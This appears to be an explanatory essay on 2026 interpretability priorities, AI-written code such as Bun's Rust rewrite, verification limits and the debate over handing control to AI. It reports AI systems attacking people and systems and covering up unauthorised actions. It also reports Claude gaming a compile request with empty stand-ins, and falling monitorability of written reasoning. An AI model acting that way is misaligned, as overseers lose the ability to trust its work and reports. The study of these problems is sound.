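On 3 December 2026, the day after AISI's report, Lindsey set out the new direction of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had aimed to understand models fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these worked together, but over the previous year it had moved towards research that it expected to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It would concentrate on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and how training carries over to new situations.

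One reason Lindsey gave, among several, was that reading outputs and written reasoning might soon catch fewer problems. Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported a similar decline in monitorability for Astra. This made it more urgent to have monitors that inspect activations directly.

Another was a series of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people and computer systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A model that deletes a log file, for example, may be hiding something or may have mistaken the file for rubbish, and developers would respond very differently in the two cases. The deletion looks the same in both, and the chain of thought may not mention the reason.

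Lindsey also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Soares had worried in 2018 that training might produce something other than what engineers had trained for. By 2026 Anthropic's team could study particular cases of this instead of arguing by analogy with evolution.

The new priorities are compatible with Amodei's goal of detecting most problems by 2027, because a developer can detect a problem without understanding the whole model. They are less compatible with Olah's original hope of turning a network into something like readable source code. A deception monitor can alert someone that a model is probably lying, but it does not let an engineer trace the calculation line by line, as Olah's group had done for a few curve detectors.

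### Attitudes, results and incidents

Anthropic's decision to invest in interpretability is the clearest case of an earlier attitude shaping what a laboratory did. Olah had held that attitude since his time at Google, and Amodei later wrote that the founders chose the direction deliberately. If some practitioners were indifferent to understanding networks, their indifference influenced the decision at most by giving the founders something to oppose. Amodei recalled a conventional wisdom that networks were inscrutable, but people could believe that and still think understanding them was worthwhile.

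DeepMind changed its approach mainly because of technical results. Nanda and colleagues cited disappointing tests, their own poor choice of measure and the rapid progress of AI. They added that the strongest argument was now simply that the new approach seemed to have more impact. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk Nanda gave the next day, began with case studies that had influenced his thinking. The team's emphasis on tests resembles LeCun's argument in 2017 that testing is what ultimately matters, but they reached it by trying the alternative. Ngo saw the change as part of an older attitude. He thought AI researchers had once tried to understand thinking, but with the rise of deep learning had set that aside in favour of measures that were easier to read. This may be true of the field, but DeepMind's team had spent years on the kind of research he thought the field had abandoned.

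Incidents had more influence in 2026, and Lindsey cited them directly. OpenAI wrote that it had tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though these changes concerned security and monitoring more than interpretability. Technical results also mattered to Anthropic's change, since the laboratories had measured the decline in monitorability. Anthropic changed course in the year after DeepMind did, and DeepMind's main example had been the work of Lindsey's team, so ideas had clearly passed between them. But the order of events does not establish that one laboratory followed the other. Anthropic describes its approach as evolving from mapping models' mechanisms to applying its methods to real models.

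OpenAI's intentions are less clear. In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the company had talked with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, about buying it or forming a partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had studied curve detectors with Olah at OpenAI and was now at Goodfire.

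## Human control when learned systems write the code, 2025 to December 2026

Neural networks had begun to write ordinary source code while interpretability researchers were trying to read their weights. In his 2017 essay, Karpathy expected trained models to replace code. He did not consider that a model might produce code that a programmer could open, test and correct line by line. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reported that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and later 75%, which human developers then reviewed. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

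This could give people back much of the control they had lost to learned software, but only if someone reads the code or has another good reason to trust it.

### Programming in English

In February 2025 Karpathy posted on X about "vibe coding", in which a person tells a model what to build and forgets that the code exists. He accepted all the model's changes without reading them and pasted error messages back without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was fine for throwaway weekend projects.

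In a talk that June he extended his earlier numbering of software. Software 1.0 was code, Software 2.0 was weights, and in Software 3.0 people program a language model with prompts in English. A bank could write, "Approve applicants who can comfortably repay this loan." Any employee could read and change that sentence, but could not tell from it whether the model would approve applicant A, who earns 28,000 and has no missed payments. The meaning of "comfortably" depends on the model's weights, which make up most of the program and which the employee can't read.

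The bank could instead ask the model to write a loan program. The model might produce the same three-line rule a programmer would have written. That rule runs without the model, gives the same answer every time and is just as easy to change. People can judge the rule without understanding the model's weights.

Karpathy did not recommend vibe coding for serious work. In the June talk he said a 10,000-line change was little use to him if he still had to check it for bugs, and he advised people to keep AI "on a leash" by working in small steps. In October he said he had written nanochat, a small chatbot project, almost entirely by hand, because coding agents (models that edit files and run commands over many steps) had not helped. By January 2026 agents were writing about 80% of his code. He still advised people to watch them closely, because their errors had shifted from simple ones toward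 subtle conceptual ones. A month later he proposed the name "agentic engineering" for professional work in which people direct agents and oversee the results.

Vibe coding and agentic engineering differ in whether anyone checks the code, and that difference can fade. In May the developer Simon Willison wrote a post called "Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like", listed in Willison (2026).

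### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, so he had a reason to present the project well, though he also published a list of its mistakes.

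He wanted to get rid of a class of memory bugs. A Zig programmer has to write the instruction that releases each piece of memory. If she forgets it, the program slowly uses up the computer's memory, and if the program uses memory after releasing it, it may crash. In safe Rust, a subset of the language, programs release memory automatically, and the compiler rejects any that would use memory after releasing it.

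The specification was mostly the old program's 535,496 lines of code, because the new program was supposed to behave the same way. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other copies of Claude worked out and recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

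At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the change without the reasoning behind it and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code handed memory to another library to close later, then released it immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing copy found that the library would be using memory that had already been released.

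The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, a hundred times the size Karpathy had complained about. At 400 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful review, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read it. Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original and checked that the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies, but he could not have read it all in 11 days.

Sumner relied more on tests. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they worked on either version. On one Linux system they made 1,386,826 separate checks. He made sure that the tests were really running, and merged the new code only when all of them passed on every platform.

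When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions to the agents instead of correcting the code by hand. When he asked for all the parts of the program to compile, Claude put empty stand-ins in place of some functions that would not compile. This met the request in the way that a cleaning robot could meet a goal of seeing no mess by switching off its camera. Sumner had noticed suspiciously long comments defending such workarounds, so he told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

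The work used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year. Version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, and the rewrite introduced 19 known new ones, all since repaired. Some of the old bugs may have been due more to Bun than to Zig. Andrew Kelley recalled in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Sumner, as a newcomer, had rushed into problems he was not yet equipped to solve. As Zig's creator, Kelley was not a neutral judge, but Sumner also wrote that other Zig users did not have Bun's bugs.

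Bun's engineers can still repair the program themselves, because the Rust code follows the old Zig code almost line by line. This mattered in the weeks after the rewrite, when American export controls made the Fable model unavailable, as Gergely Orosz reported in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* A team that did not understand its own code would have had to wait for Fable to return or hope that another model could make the repairs.

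The developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quoted, concluded that programming languages had become interchangeable, since Bun could probably move to any of them in a week or two. That may be right for Bun, which had a working program to copy and more than a million checks, both built up by its team over about five years. A new product has no existing program or checks to work from.

### Slower rewrites and the 88% figure

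GitHub took longer to do a rewrite of similar size. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. GitHub also had an existing product that showed what the new version should do.

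The slower pace gave people more time to read the code, but one person still could not have read all of it. The project produced about 7,600 lines a day, which would take one person 19 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Three or four people could have kept up if they had done little else.

Google DeepMind has published a broader measure. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that in October 2026 AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The figure is a useful sign that people remained involved, but it does not show how often they read the code, because someone can steer a change with one sentence and never open the file. A count of changes also gives a spelling correction the same weight as a new security system.

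Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that AI had automated some parts of the laboratory's research and development but had not significantly accelerated the whole. A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant help with particular tasks. The report is better evidence than a remark in an interview, though it may have gone out of date quickly.

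### What reviewers and tests missed

The bugs that got through Bun's checks show where each kind of check is weak. Most came from code that looked the same in the two languages but behaved differently. For example, one line of the old program added a file to a list and confirmed that the result was as expected. The Rust line looked almost identical, but Rust leaves that kind of confirmation out of the version it builds for users, so that version didn't add the file either. The code still worked in the version that developers use to find bugs, and a reviewer comparing the two lines, whether a person or a model, would have seen a good match.

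Another bug came from a temporary number that nobody replaced before the merge. The old program stored long file names in blocks of 2,048. The translated code used blocks of 64, with a comment explaining that the number was a placeholder until a later phase. As a result, the program could hold about 270,000 such names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects reached the limit. Anyone who read the comment could have understood the problem, so either nobody read it or nobody acted on it.

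Using more reviewers helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose a translation has 1,000 faults and two reviewers each find 90% of them. About 10 faults remain if the reviewers miss faults independently, but 100 remain if they miss the same ones. Two copies of the same model would probably leave a number in between. Starting each reviewer fresh and hiding the author's reasoning, as Sumner did, prevents that reasoning from misleading the reviewer, but it does not give the reviewer any knowledge the author lacked.

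Tests have a similar problem when the model that writes the code also writes the tests. Suppose the bank allows no more than one missed payment, but the model writes a rule that requires fewer than one. It then tests an applicant with no missed payments, who should be accepted, and one with two, who should be refused. Both tests pass, but the program refuses everyone with exactly one missed payment. Tests written beforehand by people who know the rule are safer, and Bun's tests came from years of use.

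Passing tests is also a poor indicator of whether code is good enough to keep. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about their code in late 2026. But passing tests and passing review are still different standards, because a test can check only what someone thought to write down.

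In November 2025 Karpathy wrote that Software 1.0 easily automates what people can specify, while Software 2.0 easily automates what they can verify. Coding agents fit this description well because they improve fastest at work that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves people to judge the rest.

### Proofs that cover every case

Formal verification, the proof method that computer scientists argued over in the 1970s, covers every permitted input. Suppose the bank wants a program to divide a loan into 12 monthly payments, ignoring interest. The first requirement is that the payments add up to the loan.

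The simplest program divides the amount by 12, rounds down to a whole cent and charges that sum every month. A test with a loan of 120,000 cents passes, since 12 payments of 10,000 are exactly right. To prove the program correct, however, someone has to deal with any amount at all:

loan = 12 × q + r, where q is the rounded payment and r is a remainder from 0 to 11

The program collects 12 × q, which equals the loan only when r is zero. The failed proof shows that the program gets the total wrong for every loan where r is not zero. For a loan of 100,000 cents, q is 8,333 and r is 4, so the bank loses four cents.

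| Program | Payments on 100,000 cents | Adds up to the loan | Payments differ by at most a cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round down | 12 of 8,333 | No | Yes |
| Everything in the first month | 100,000, then 11 of zero | Yes | No |
| Remainder in the last month | 11 of 8,333, then 8,337 | Yes | No |
| Spread the remainder | 4 of 8,334, then 8 of 8,333 | Yes | Yes |

The second program meets the first requirement for every possible loan, and no customer would accept it. The bank therefore has to add the requirement in the last column. The fourth program satisfies both, because it charges q + 1 in the first r months and q in the others:

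r × (q + 1) + (12 − r) × q = 12 × q + r = the loan

Someone writes the requirements in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof that the code meets them. The checker rejects a false step whether a person or a model wrote it. This answers part of the objection that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised in 1979, because people can rely on a proof that nobody wants to read.

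Rust's compiler does a limited version of this. It guarantees that safe code cannot use memory after releasing it, whatever the input, which a million tests could not do for Bun's users. But it does not check whether the program does the right thing with that memory, so it accepted both the missing file and the blocks of 64. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers must ensure some of this safety themselves, often because the code works with libraries in other languages.

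Full proofs used to take too much work for most software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues reported verifying seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was roughly 200,000 lines long, and the project took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, a program as large as the new Bun would take nearly 1,800 person-years to verify.

Models have made proofs much easier to write. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, described how his colleague Kim Morrison had used Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. This is a strong guarantee about real software, but a program that didn't compress files at all would also satisfy it.

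That November, Anthropic released a much harder proof, written by AI, together with a version for Lean. It solved VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Writing long proofs is no longer the main obstacle. But mathematicians had agreed decades earlier on what this problem meant, and there is no such agreed statement for a payroll, with its thousands of changing rules.

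Even an expert's specification can be wrong. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and his colleagues examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs. They found none in the protocols central to the proofs. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the surrounding software and from faults in the specifications and the verification tools.

A model can also help by drafting requirements or producing odd cases. For example, it could show the bank the plan that collects everything in the first month. Somebody at the bank would still have to decide whether the plan is acceptable, and would need to know enough about the bank's customers to see why it isn't. Judging requirements and cases is a smaller job than reading a million lines of code, but people can do it badly if they approve requirements as carelessly as Karpathy accepted code.

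### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the AI companies argued in public about a larger transfer of control. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it is hard to tell how common the view was.

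Mills also quoted Amodei, who had told the New York Times in February that he favoured letting AI make decisions when lives or safety are at stake, once society has had time to adapt. The usual argument for this compares AI with self-driving cars, where insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths once statistics show that the machine is safer. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

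Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both opposed a handover to AI, though neither named Anthropic. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit, Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

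Amodei replied the day Axios published its report. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its reporting.

Anthropic's CEO complained mainly that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea", but Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quoted him as saying that more autonomy in such tasks was "clearly desirable in many cases". He accepted that some uses might have to slow down or stop to protect jobs, and that AI might need limits on how independently it builds its successors.

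Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Amodei had a point, since all of these companies were selling systems that do more and more work without supervision. His criticism also applies to Anthropic, which had first sold shares to the public a week earlier and had its own reasons to reassure people.

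Altman, Wang and Amodei all rejected rule by AI, so their stated positions were closer than the quarrel suggested. The harder cases are tasks that decide how other people are treated. When an AI writes a bank's entire loan program, the income limit it chooses determines who can borrow. The bank has made that decision only if someone there has read the limit and agreed to it. Otherwise the AI has set lending policy, though nobody voted for a handover or even noticed one. In 1972 Weizenbaum had described officials who were in much the same position without any machine having taken power from them.
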